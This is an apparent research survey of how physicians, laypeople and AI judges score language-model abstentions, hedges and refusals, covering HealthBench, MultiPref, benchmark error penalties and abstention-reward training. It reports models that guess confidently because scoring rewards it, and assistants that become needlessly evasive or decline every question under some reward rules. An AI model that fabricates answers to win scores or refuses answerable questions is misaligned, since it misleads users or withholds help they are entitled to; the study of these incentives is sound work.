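*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi et al., 2026) compared how five physicians and ten laypeople rated replies from ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 questions from r/AskDocs, a forum where people ask doctors for advice. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and gave ChatGPT the highest scores for accuracy and completeness. The laypeople rated all three models favourably, with little difference between them.

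But the groups used different scales. Physicians scored logical consistency, accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm, while laypeople scored how easy the reply was to understand, how easy it was to act on, and how much they trusted it. If all three models write clearly, physicians might have given them equal marks for clarity too. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's replies harder to understand when physicians found them more accurate and complete. This can happen without either group misjudging anything, since a fuller reply is often harder to read.

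The experiment also can't show whether experts catch more hallucinations, because there were few errors to notice. The physicians flagged a hallucinated fact only once in 450 ratings. Afolabi and colleagues didn't measure declining.

An older Google study, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023), has the same problem with scales. Physicians judged medical answers on qualities such as accuracy and possible harm, while six laypeople judged relevance and helpfulness. When physicians compared two answers, one question was which answer left out more of the important information. A reply that asked about the patient's medical history before answering would probably do badly on that question. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that asking for more information may sometimes be the better response, but they didn't evaluate multi-turn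 conversations.

### How far physicians agree about hedging

HealthBench, a test of medical AI that OpenAI released in 2025, deals with doubt more directly and has a theme called "responding under uncertainty". Physicians judged whether replies met criteria, including some on hedging and asking for context. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Each judgement covers one reply and one criterion, and two physicians usually judged each case.

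Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases overall. Of the seven themes, hedging had the lowest disagreement rate, at 19.2%, compared with 25.8% for emergency referrals and 30.0% for seeking context.

The low disagreement rate for hedging may not mean that physicians share a clear standard. Overall, they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases. The physicians' actual overall disagreement rate was 22.5%, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement. If they also marked the hedging criteria as met 77% of the time, the kappa for hedging would be about 0.46. If they did so 89% of the time, it would be only about 0.02, because they would agree much more often by chance.

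The type of uncertainty seems to matter more. In a separate process, physicians agreed on labels for a subset of HealthBench's prompts, distinguishing uncertainty that more information could reduce from uncertainty that medicine can't yet resolve. The uncertainty in the question about a dog's prednisone dose is reducible, since the user could supply the dog's weight.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
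|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only irreducible: medicine has no settled answer | 13.4% |
| Some reducible: missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed about replies roughly twice as often when the prompt left something out as when the question was clear, but no more often when medicine couldn't settle the question. When a prompt leaves something out, a model can ask a question, cover several possibilities or answer on an assumption, and physicians may differ on which is best. The difference may also arise because different criteria apply to different prompts, and some criteria are harder to judge. The type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

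Removing unusually strict or lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. Differences in how readily individuals marked a criterion as met accounted for 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, and when Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. Most of the variation came from how a particular physician judged a particular reply on a particular criterion. No physician judged the same case twice, so it's impossible to tell lasting differences of opinion from inconsistency.

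HealthBench has no crowdworker ratings to compare with its physicians' ratings. It also measures whether physicians think a reply met a given criterion, not whether they liked the reply. A physician could agree that a reply hedged appropriately and still prefer one that gave a firm answer.

A later version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases in which clinicians ask the questions. *InclusionMed* (2026), which uses it as one of several medical tests, reports that physicians developed a separate rubric for each case and that the final score adjusts for the reply's length. That adjustment could matter for caveats, because stock warnings make replies longer.

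### Experts and ordinary raters in MultiPref

The preference dataset MultiPref allows a direct comparison of experts with ordinary crowdworkers. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two people with a graduate degree in a relevant field and two crowdworkers judged each pair of answers.

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared the two groups on 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. On another 14.4%, one group chose a winner and the other called a tie. Jha expects more of these reversals among the remaining pairs, which are probably harder to judge, but the share of reversals across the whole dataset ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how one counts a split between two experts.

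Expertise may not have caused the 9.2% reversal rate, since any two groups of two people will sometimes disagree. Jha doesn't report the same comparison for two mixed groups, each with one expert and one crowdworker. If those groups also chose opposite winners on about 9% of pairs, expertise would explain none of the reversals.

A second dataset in the same paper gives some reason for doubt. Jha compared the benchmark's own authors with recruited experts on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations with human votes. These two skilled groups favored opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 items, almost as often as MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers did, although the prompts and models were different.

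The two experts in MultiPref also disagreed on 50.1% of pairs. That is much higher than the 22.5% for HealthBench physicians, but the tasks aren't comparable. The physicians applied a written criterion and chose between two verdicts, while MultiPref's experts compared two replies overall and could also call a tie.

Jha gives no separate results for refusals. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed each model's overall win rate by less than three percentage points and left the ranking of the six models the same. But pairs on which raters split over complying or refusing make up only about 2% of MultiPref, so even a strong disagreement between the two groups about refusals would barely affect these win rates. Because MultiPref records which group each rater belonged to, researchers could answer the question by labelling the refusals and comparing the groups' votes.

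### When experts dislike caution more

Experts may also be harsher than laypeople on caution that adds nothing. "Please consult a doctor" may reassure a patient, but a doctor learns nothing from it. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 replies from 41 models to questions about mental health care. The models recommended consulting a professional in 95% of replies to patients and caregivers, and in 66% of replies to clinicians with the same cases.

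Two proposed methods for grading medical AI penalize unhelpful caution. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives a generic suggestion to see a doctor 2 points out of 5. A reply earns 3 for naming the source of the doubt, such as a missing chest X-ray, and can earn 5 if it also separates what is established from what is only possible and identifies a sensible next step. *MIRA* (2026) marks replies down when disclaimers dominate them or a referral replaces the answer. Both methods reflect their designers' views of a good reply and don't show how a typical physician would score one.

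Suppose we change the illustration so that an expert notices 90% of errors but scores an unhelpful referral −0.5 instead of 0. Answering then scores higher on average than the referral when the model's chance of being right is above about 17%. For a layperson who notices 65% of errors and scores the referral 0, the threshold is about 23%. The expert's scores would therefore encourage more guessing, even though the expert notices more errors.

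But an expert can also tell when caution is justified. A cardiologist knows whether a question about a drug has a standard answer or depends on a test result that the user hasn't mentioned. The cardiologist can mark down "I can't say" in the first case and reward it in the second. A layperson who can't tell the cases apart will probably give both replies similar scores. A model trained on expert ratings could therefore learn when to decline, even if those ratings lowered the average score for declining.

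What laypeople think of generic caveats is less clear. Denecke and Gabarron found that disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion, but didn't ask whether people liked the disclaimers. In *Objection Overruled!* (2024), laypeople who didn't know the source of legal advice were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's. *Objection Overruled!* notes that lawyers tend to hedge and present both sides, which might have put people off. But the advice also differed in length and complexity, so the result can't be attributed to hedging. The study also doesn't show how lawyers would score a model that declined to give legal advice.

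### Knowing the subject and knowing the task

An "expert" rater may be someone who knows the subject or someone trained in how to rate. MultiPref's experts qualified through their degrees. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), the "Expert Group" consisted of highly educated in-house annotators who had completed several rounds of annotation training. They rated replies on general knowledge, logic, mathematics and other topics, so they can't all have been specialists in everything they judged.

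Subject knowledge and training in the task should affect scores differently. Subject knowledge helps raters notice errors, which lowers the score for guessing. Training can change the score for declining itself, for example if raters are taught to prefer "I don't know" to a fabricated answer. A trained rater with no medical knowledge could follow that rule and still reward an invented dose that looked plausible, while an untrained doctor would be more likely to catch the false dose but might mark down "I don't know" as unhelpful.

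Subject experts need training too. *Thomson* (2026), a company paper on collecting ratings from professionals such as clinicians and lawyers, recommends checking the written guidelines for gaps before any expert sees them, because experts may otherwise interpret the same instructions differently. The recommendation is based on the company's experience, not a controlled comparison.

Professional background can give raters a shared understanding of a term, as it did in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025). In 48% of conversations with a reply that experts typically judged dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. A similar gap could affect how raters score a curt refusal to someone in distress, although the study didn't test refusals.

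In other cases, experts disagree because of their professional backgrounds. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that mental health specialists disagreed about the safety of AI replies because they held different clinical philosophies, and argues that averaging their scores can't resolve the disagreement. Training could get such specialists to apply the same rule about when an AI should decline, and their ratings would then agree more closely. But someone would have to choose the rule, and the ratings would reflect that choice as well as the specialists' clinical judgement.

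## How do instructions and rubrics change the score?

If an expert and a layperson follow the same written rule for scoring answers that decline, their scores depend less on what each knows or likes. The rule is usually a benchmark's scoring scheme for factual questions, and a page of instructions or a rubric for open-ended replies. These rules differ so much that the same "I don't know" can earn full marks under one and no marks under another.

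### One abstention, several scores

| Scoring rule | Right answer | "I don't know" | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong grading | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| TruthfulQA, truth only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SimpleQA | "Correct" | "Not attempted" | "Incorrect" |
| AA-Omniscience | 1 | 0 | −1 |

TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, has separate scores for truth and informativeness. "I don't know" contains nothing false, so it counts as true but uninformative. A model that declined every question would get 100% for truth and 0% for answers that are both true and informative.

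SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, has a separate grade for answers the model did not attempt. But developers often quote only accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, which treats "not attempted" and "incorrect" alike. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

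AA-Omniscience subtracts a point for each error. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, reports that only three of the 36 models in the benchmark's 2025 results scored above zero. A program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored zero, at least as high as the other 33 models.

### How sure a model should be before it answers

The earlier calculation of when a guess is worth more to a user than "I don't know" also applies to benchmarks. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error loses k points, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above k / (1 + k).

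| Points lost for an error (k) | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above | Expected score for an answer with a 60% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

With no penalty for wrong answers (k = 0), even a random guess at Adam Kalai's birthday has a better expected score than "I don't know". The guess has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so any penalty above 1/364 of a point would make abstaining the better choice.

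A benchmark can also reward abstention instead of penalising errors. Scoring 1 for a right answer, 0.75 for an abstention and 0 for an error creates the same 75% threshold as an error penalty of k = 3. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version for instructions because it is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, it makes sense to answer only when more than 75% sure.

The choice of k can change which model ranks first. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained versions of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on difficult mathematics problems with different penalties for errors. The last four columns of the table below show their results under the scoring rule, per 100 problems.

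| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Score, k = 0 | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 3 | Score, k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | 88.6 | 77.2 | 54.4 | −14.0 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.3 | 87.6 | 81.4 | 68.9 | 31.4 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 62.9 | 60.1 | 54.6 | 38.1 |

Of the three models, the one that almost never abstains scores highest under ordinary accuracy, by one point. With a penalty of k = 9, it scores lowest, and the most cautious model scores highest despite solving about 26 fewer problems.

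### Do benchmarks keep models guessing?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues first explain how hallucinations arise in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the hallucination rate on such facts should be at least about the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a newly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

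The proof compares writing an answer with the simpler task of labelling a given answer valid or invalid. A model that can't tell valid answers from invalid ones will also generate invalid ones, at a rate at least roughly twice that of its labelling mistakes.

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but developers also want high benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that admits uncertainty and one that always guesses. The one that guesses scores higher when answers are marked only right or wrong. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses an AI judge with a ten-point rubric, but "I don't know" may still score below a "fair" reply that contains a hallucination.

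They conclude that adding a few hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. They propose adding error penalties to those benchmarks and stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can adjust its caution. The 2026 version calls this an "open rubric". (The 2025 version lists a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

To test whether open rubrics would change a developer's incentives, Kalai and colleagues ran four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on SimpleQA. They added a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy, the safeguard looked harmful because it removed some right answers along with the wrong ones. When the rubric was stated, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty they tried, including zero. At zero, they instructed the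 models to choose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

The experiment shows that a developer would have a reason to adopt the safeguard, but it doesn't show that current models guess because of benchmark scores. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the 2025 paper, also by Kalai and colleagues, that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Testing whether benchmark scores are why models guess would require changing the main benchmarks and checking whether the next models abstained more.

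Ravikumar agrees that benchmarks need to change but argues this won't be enough. Benchmark scores influence which models developers release and promote. They affect training directly only when developers train on the benchmark's questions, and they don't determine how cautious a medical or legal product should be. Ravikumar also limits the proposal to questions with a single checkable answer, because it is unclear how to score a long reply that is partly right and partly withheld.

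A model may also ignore the stated penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of 2025 that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for an error and none for abstaining. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100 points, they should have answered only when more than 99% sure.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, had more success with instructions alone. They told the model it would get 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, asked it to state its confidence, and added principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." On questions about obscure facts, the share GPT-5 mini answered fell from 97% to 56%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%. The announced payoff for abstaining made the most difference.

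The questions may explain part of the contrast. Mohamadi and colleagues used school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science, while Zong and colleagues chose facts that the model got wrong about half the time. Zong and colleagues also rewarded the model for abstaining, but GPT-5 mini still answered too often. Under their scoring, answering was worthwhile only above a 70% chance of being right, and the model was right on about 64% of the questions it answered.

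Answer rates varied widely when Zong and colleagues told models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, without stating a scoring penalty or how uncertain they had to be. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama 3 8B only 0.2%.

### What developers told human raters

Instructions for human raters usually rank qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness without giving them numerical weights. OpenAI used two different rankings for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. It told labellers to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same labeller could therefore prefer a useful-looking guess to "I don't know" in training and reverse that choice in the evaluation.

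OpenAI also selected labellers partly for their agreement with its own researchers, as Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*. The researchers' views on declining could therefore influence the data through hiring as well as through the instructions.

Anthropic's early crowdworkers decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. When they picked the more harmless of two replies, a stock "I can't answer that" was a safe choice. The assistant trained on their choices often gave such replies to sensitive questions.

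Later in 2022, Anthropic published a paper on Constitutional AI, a method in which an AI judges harmlessness using written principles. To compare models for the paper, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful, open reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. Under this instruction, the harmlessness score of an assistant trained in the older way fell during training. Anthropic suspected that the assistant was becoming more evasive, which raters had tended to reward under the old instruction but penalised under the new one. The assistants trained with Constitutional AI were almost never evasive and scored higher.

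The new instruction applied only to the comparisons, so it can't be what made the new assistants less evasive. Anthropic also didn't have raters judge the same replies under both instructions, which would have measured the instruction's effect directly. The change concerned safety refusals and gave raters no guidance on an honest "I don't know", which they could mistake for evasion.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, covers cases where a model doesn't know the answer. According to Kalai and colleagues, it ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't assign numbers. The first version, from May 2024, also included hedged answers in the ranking, from best to worst: confident right answer, hedged right answer, no answer, hedged wrong answer, confident wrong answer.

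This order is compatible with almost any degree of caution. Suppose a confident correct answer scores 1 point, a hedged correct answer 0.8, an abstention 0, a hedged error −1 and a confident error −3. A model should then abstain below a 56% chance of being right, hedge between 56% and 91%, and answer confidently above that. If a confident error scored −1.1 instead, the order would stay the same, but hedging would never be the best choice. Answering confidently would score better than hedging above about a 33% chance of being right, and abstaining would score better than both below 52%.

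### A legal rule that puts abstention first

A rule can also make the value of abstaining depend on the evidence the model is given. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, did this for systems that look up legal documents and answer from them. For each of 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia, they assembled six sets of passages, three that included the passage with the answer and three that left it out.

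Four language models answered each question from each set, producing 2,400 replies. An AI judge labelled the replies, and a fixed rule compared them in pairs:

- If the passages lack the answer, an abstention beats any attempt, and nothing else counts.
- If the passages contain the answer, an attempt beats an abstention. Between two attempts, the rule looks first at whether the passages support the reply, then at whether it is correct, and then at whether it is complete.

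This gave 3,600 comparisons. About two-thirds were ties, which the researchers discarded, leaving 1,220 preference pairs.

| Do the passages contain the answer? | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Abstention | Attempt | 347 |
| Yes | Attempt | Abstention | 610 |
| Yes | Better attempt | Worse attempt | 263 |

The rule ranks abstention first when evidence is missing, but abstentions lost 64% of their comparisons with attempted answers. The models that wrote the replies had often declined questions they could have answered from the passages.

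Under this rule, when the passages lack the answer, "I don't know" scores higher than a correct answer from the model's memory. That is reasonable for a research tool whose users need a source for every claim. When the passages contain the answer, a wrong attempt scores higher than an abstention, because the rule ranks responses first by whether the model tried to answer and only then by whether it was right. A model that can't find the relevant passage among nine others would therefore score higher by making up an answer than by saying it couldn't find one.

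Franzone and colleagues then trained small models to pick the preferred reply. Ministral-8B chose correctly 59.3% of the time before training (chance is 50%) and 61.9% after training on the legal pairs. The gain was small partly because a model could learn to judge replies by their length instead of the evidence. Preferred abstentions averaged 12 tokens (words or parts of words) against 104 for the rejected attempts, while preferred attempts averaged 94 against 11 for the rejected abstentions.

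Accuracy rose to 84.9% after the researchers rewrote replies to make their lengths more similar and added general-purpose pairs. The test pairs had gone through the same kind of rewriting, so the figure may not hold for the short abstentions that models normally write.

No lawyer checked the labels. Three other AI judges labelled the same replies, and using their labels reversed only 1.2% of the preferences, but the judges could all make the same mistakes. The experiment also didn't test whether an assistant trained with the reward model would abstain at the right times.

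### Training with credit for abstaining

Other researchers have trained models directly on rules that give abstention a value. In the mathematics experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues, a penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and reduced right answers by only one per 100 problems. Larger penalties can make a model decline far too often. When the researchers trained a smaller model on logic puzzles, a penalty of 10 made it usefully cautious, but a penalty of 20 made it decline every puzzle.

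With the penalty of 10, the model was also too cautious early in training, when it declined 97% of the easier puzzles. It later declined only about 10% of them, while still declining more than 95% of the hard ones. A developer who stopped training too early would have concluded that the penalty had made the model worse.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on four-option multiple-choice medical questions. They kept the penalty for an error at 1 and varied the reward for "I don't know". If the reward for abstaining is r, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2.

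| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Granite-2B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen-4B: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

With a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, the threshold equals the chance of guessing one of four answers at random, so abstaining never scores better on average than guessing, and neither model abstained. At 0.3, the weaker Granite model declined every question and so scored 0.3 points per question. It would have scored about 0.32 under the same rule if it had behaved as it did at a reward of 0. That difference is too small to mean much with a test set of about 100 questions, but it shows how little a model may gain from continuing to answer.

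Qwen's result at 0.3 is more useful, but the model still lost nearly one right answer for every wrong one it avoided. Compared with the untrained model, which had no option to abstain, wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3% and right answers from 67.5% to 48%.

Another way to prevent needless abstention is to penalise it. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. On an answerable question, the model earned 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lost 1 point for "I don't know". On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, plus another 0.7 if the model correctly explained what was missing. They then repeated the training with a smaller penalty for needless abstention, and again with no penalty.

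| Cost of needless "I don't know" | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 18.8% | 9.4% | 48.8% |
| 0 | 36.2% | 82.4% | 46.1% |
| 0.5 | 22.8% | 63.9% | 57.1% |
| 1 | 20.4% | 68.1% | 57.2% |

When the model wasn't penalized for abstaining needlessly, it declined over a third of the questions it should have answered. A penalty of 1 brought that rate almost back to its starting level, and the model still declined far more of the unanswerable questions than it had at the start.

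The rewards help explain this. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem if it is answerable, and can explain what is missing if it isn't. With no penalty for needless abstention, "I don't know" has the higher expected reward when the model's estimated chance that the problem is unanswerable is above 33%. With a penalty of 1, the threshold rises to 60%.

But this rule teaches a model to abstain when a question has no answer, rather than when the model can't answer it. The question of Kalai's birthday has an answer, so a model that couldn't answer it would lose a point for saying so and nothing for inventing a date. The legal rule has the same weakness, because it too rewards abstention according to whether the question was answerable. The rules used by Mohamadi and Jha avoid this by scoring a wrong answer below an abstention on every question.

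### What a rubric leaves to the rater

Rubrics for open-ended replies rarely specify how much to penalize an error compared with an abstention. Two raters told to reward "helpful and truthful" replies can therefore follow the same rubric and rank a guess and "I don't know" in opposite orders, as in the earlier example of the pub quiz and the dog's medicine.

Buyl and colleagues tried to measure this freedom in two datasets of human preferences about safety, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. They had GPT-4o decide which of two replies better followed each of 21 principles, such as avoiding harm. The principles conflicted in about 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, either every principle that favoured a reply favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either reply.

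When principles conflict, a rater has to choose which matters more, and answers that decline are an obvious source of such conflicts. In an example from Buyl and colleagues, "Take an aspirin" scores better on helpfulness, while "See a doctor" scores better on referring people to experts. A list of principles can't settle this unless it also ranks them for the case at hand. HealthBench's physicians had less of this problem because they judged one written criterion at a time.

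Even when the principles favoured the same reply, human raters chose the other one in 28.9% of cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, but the raters had never seen these 21 principles, and GPT-4o may have misjudged some replies. When GPT-4o chose between the replies itself, it contradicted the principles in less than 1% of cases, which is unsurprising because it had also decided what the principles favoured. The human figures therefore reflect both carelessness and reasonable disagreement about what the principles require.

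A rubric that did set an exact price for errors would still depend on raters to find them. In the earlier illustration, a rater who noticed 58% of errors and subtracted 1 point for each would favour declining only below about a 14% chance of being right. If the rater notices a share d of errors and subtracts k points for each, the threshold becomes:

1 − 1 / (d(1 + k))

With k = 9, the same rater would favour declining below about 83%, close to a perfect rater's 90%. A harsh penalty can therefore make up for many missed errors, as long as the rater never marks a right answer as wrong.

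In Denecke and Gabarron's experiment, laypeople judging medical advice wrongly rejected about 14% of the accurate advice. At that error rate, with a penalty of k = 9 points for each rejected answer, a model that was always right would average 0.86 − 9 × 0.14, or −0.4 points, and would score higher by declining every question. At k = 3 it would average +0.44, so it would still score higher by answering.

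## Does comparing two answers penalise declining more than scoring each alone?

No study seems to have tested this directly by taking one set of abstentions and randomly assigning raters either to compare each one with an answer or to score it on its own. Related experiments show that the rating format can change the verdict, especially when the rater is an AI judge. But scoring replies separately doesn't remove the penalty for declining. In the experiments on how refusals are worded, people scored replies one at a time and still put flat refusals near the bottom of the scale.

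### Why the format could matter

If a question asks for a researcher's birthday, a rater who is shown "I don't know" beside "30 September" can see that the first reply lacks a date. A rater who sees "I don't know" alone has no fuller reply to compare it with, and may consider whether a model could be expected to know the birthday. Comparison could therefore lower the score of a justified abstention.

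Comparing two answers can also show that declining wasn't justified. A rater who sees only one reply might accept that "!! Three x 9 minus s3v3n" can't be evaluated. A second reply that gives the calculation as 3 × 9 − 7 shows that the question had an answer, so it's fair to score the first reply lower.

Older psychological research gives another reason to expect a difference. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1971 study of preference reversals, in which people chose A over B but gave B the higher number when they rated each option.

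### AI judges

The most direct comparison of the two formats uses AI judges and no human raters. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two replies each judge preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing reply in a more assertive tone, without changing its facts, and checked whether the judge now preferred it.

| AI judge | Verdicts flipped, comparing replies | Verdicts flipped, scoring each reply |
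|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.3% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.0% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 25.5% | 8.5% |
| Average | 35.5% | 9.0% |

The rewriting instructions specified a tone "leaving no room for doubt", which would probably remove any hedges, so the result is most relevant to hedged answers. The experiment didn't include abstentions, and the result is less relevant to them because replacing "I don't know" with a date changes the content as well as the tone.

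Assertiveness may not have caused all these flips. Making the losing reply wordier or more flattering flipped almost the same share of pairwise verdicts, 35.2% and 34.9% respectively. Any rewrite by a newer model might have had a similar effect. Rewriting the losing reply in its original tone could test this.

The judges also rarely called ties when they compared replies. In a second experiment, both replies followed all the formatting instructions in the prompt, and the judges had to consider only those instructions. Judges that scored each reply separately gave both the same score in 85–93% of cases, while judges that compared the replies called a tie in only 2–7%.

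Tripathi and colleagues also tested replies that broke some of the instructions. When they made the worse reply more assertive, judges comparing the pair picked the better one much less often, while judges scoring each reply alone remained accurate. In this task, at least, the separate scores were sensitive to real differences in quality. Without this result, their stability might have been explained by coarse scoring, since a judge that gives almost every reply a 6 will rarely reverse a verdict.

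AI judges of speech show a similar pattern. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) reports that they favour louder and richer clips in direct comparisons, but barely do so when scoring each clip alone. One judge gave clips nearly the same score with or without a second of silence added at each end, but preferred the padded version in only about 7% of direct comparisons. Results for other judges were mixed. The sensitivity of comparisons helps detect differences that matter, but it also lets irrelevant ones skew the result.

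### Human raters

People's verdicts also differ between formats, but it is less clear that the format is responsible. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 and, independently, pairwise choices for the same replies, then converted the scores into preferences. The two sets of verdicts matched on 40.6% of 500 pairs, against about 33% expected by chance (kappa 0.11). On 14% of pairs, raters preferred opposite replies in the two formats. On the other 45%, one format produced a winner and the other a tie.

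Much of this could be ordinary disagreement between raters. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often one person's pairwise choice matched the majority choice of three other people, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. With the same half credit, agreement between the two formats is about 63%, so changing the format produced no more disagreement than changing the rater. This comparison is approximate because the labels may combine different numbers of votes.

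The study also doesn't settle which format would favour a short reply such as "I don't know". According to the paper's abstract, people gave denser replies higher scores when rating each reply alone but favoured accuracy when comparing replies. But in an example in the paper, raters who compared two replies preferred the dense one and found the other dull, while those who scored each reply alone marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions.

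For the HelpSteer2 dataset, annotators saw a prompt with two replies, scored each from 1 to 5 on several qualities, and then chose the better one (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2-Preference*). The difference in helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the choice. But when two replies had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases.

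In HelpSteer2, annotators saw both replies while scoring each one, and they chose between them just after scoring. The two formats therefore weren't tested independently, and the data can't show how an abstention would have scored if annotators had seen it alone.

MultiPref and HelpSteer2 used different prompts and annotators as well as different formats, and they measured strong preferences differently, so the difference in their disagreement rates (39% and 24%) can't be attributed to format either. A HelpSteer2 rater who thought one reply was much better but scored the pair 4 and 3 would count as having only a slight preference, while a MultiPref rater could state a strong preference directly.

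Separate scoring has its own problem because people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts made aesthetic judgements in both formats. When they scored items individually, one expert gave the highest or lowest score 10% of the time and another 81%. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they compared pairs. If raters of AI replies vary as much, the score for an abstention will depend heavily on who rates it.

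The format of a test can also favour models trained with that format. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 replies. When people compared the picks with an older model's replies, the score-trained reward model raised the win rate by 5.3 points and the comparison-trained one by 11.2. When people scored the replies separately, the gains were about 5 and 4 points respectively. If comparisons do penalise declining unfairly, a developer who both trains and tests with them may not notice.

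### Ties and forced choices

Raters may find a guess and an abstention both acceptable, but a forced choice can't record that view. HelpSteer2's preference scale had no tie option because Wang and colleagues wanted annotators to look closely at small differences instead of staying neutral. Annotators could indicate that both replies were too bad to be worth comparing, but the researchers excluded those votes.

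Even when raters can call a tie, it may be left out of training. Bansal and colleagues dropped pairs labelled "equal" because their pairwise training method couldn't learn from them. People had given that label to 31% of pairs. A reward model trained on scores can learn from ties, because two replies can both get a 5.

Suppose 100 raters compare a guess with "I don't know". Thirty prefer the guess, ten prefer "I don't know", and 60 find both acceptable. The reward gap under the Bradley–Terry model depends on what happens to those 60 votes:

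| Treatment of the 60 undecided raters | Votes for the guess | Votes for "I don't know" | Reward gap in favour of the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split evenly between the replies | 60 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Left out | 30 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Forced to choose, and all pick the fuller reply | 90 | 10 | 2.2 |

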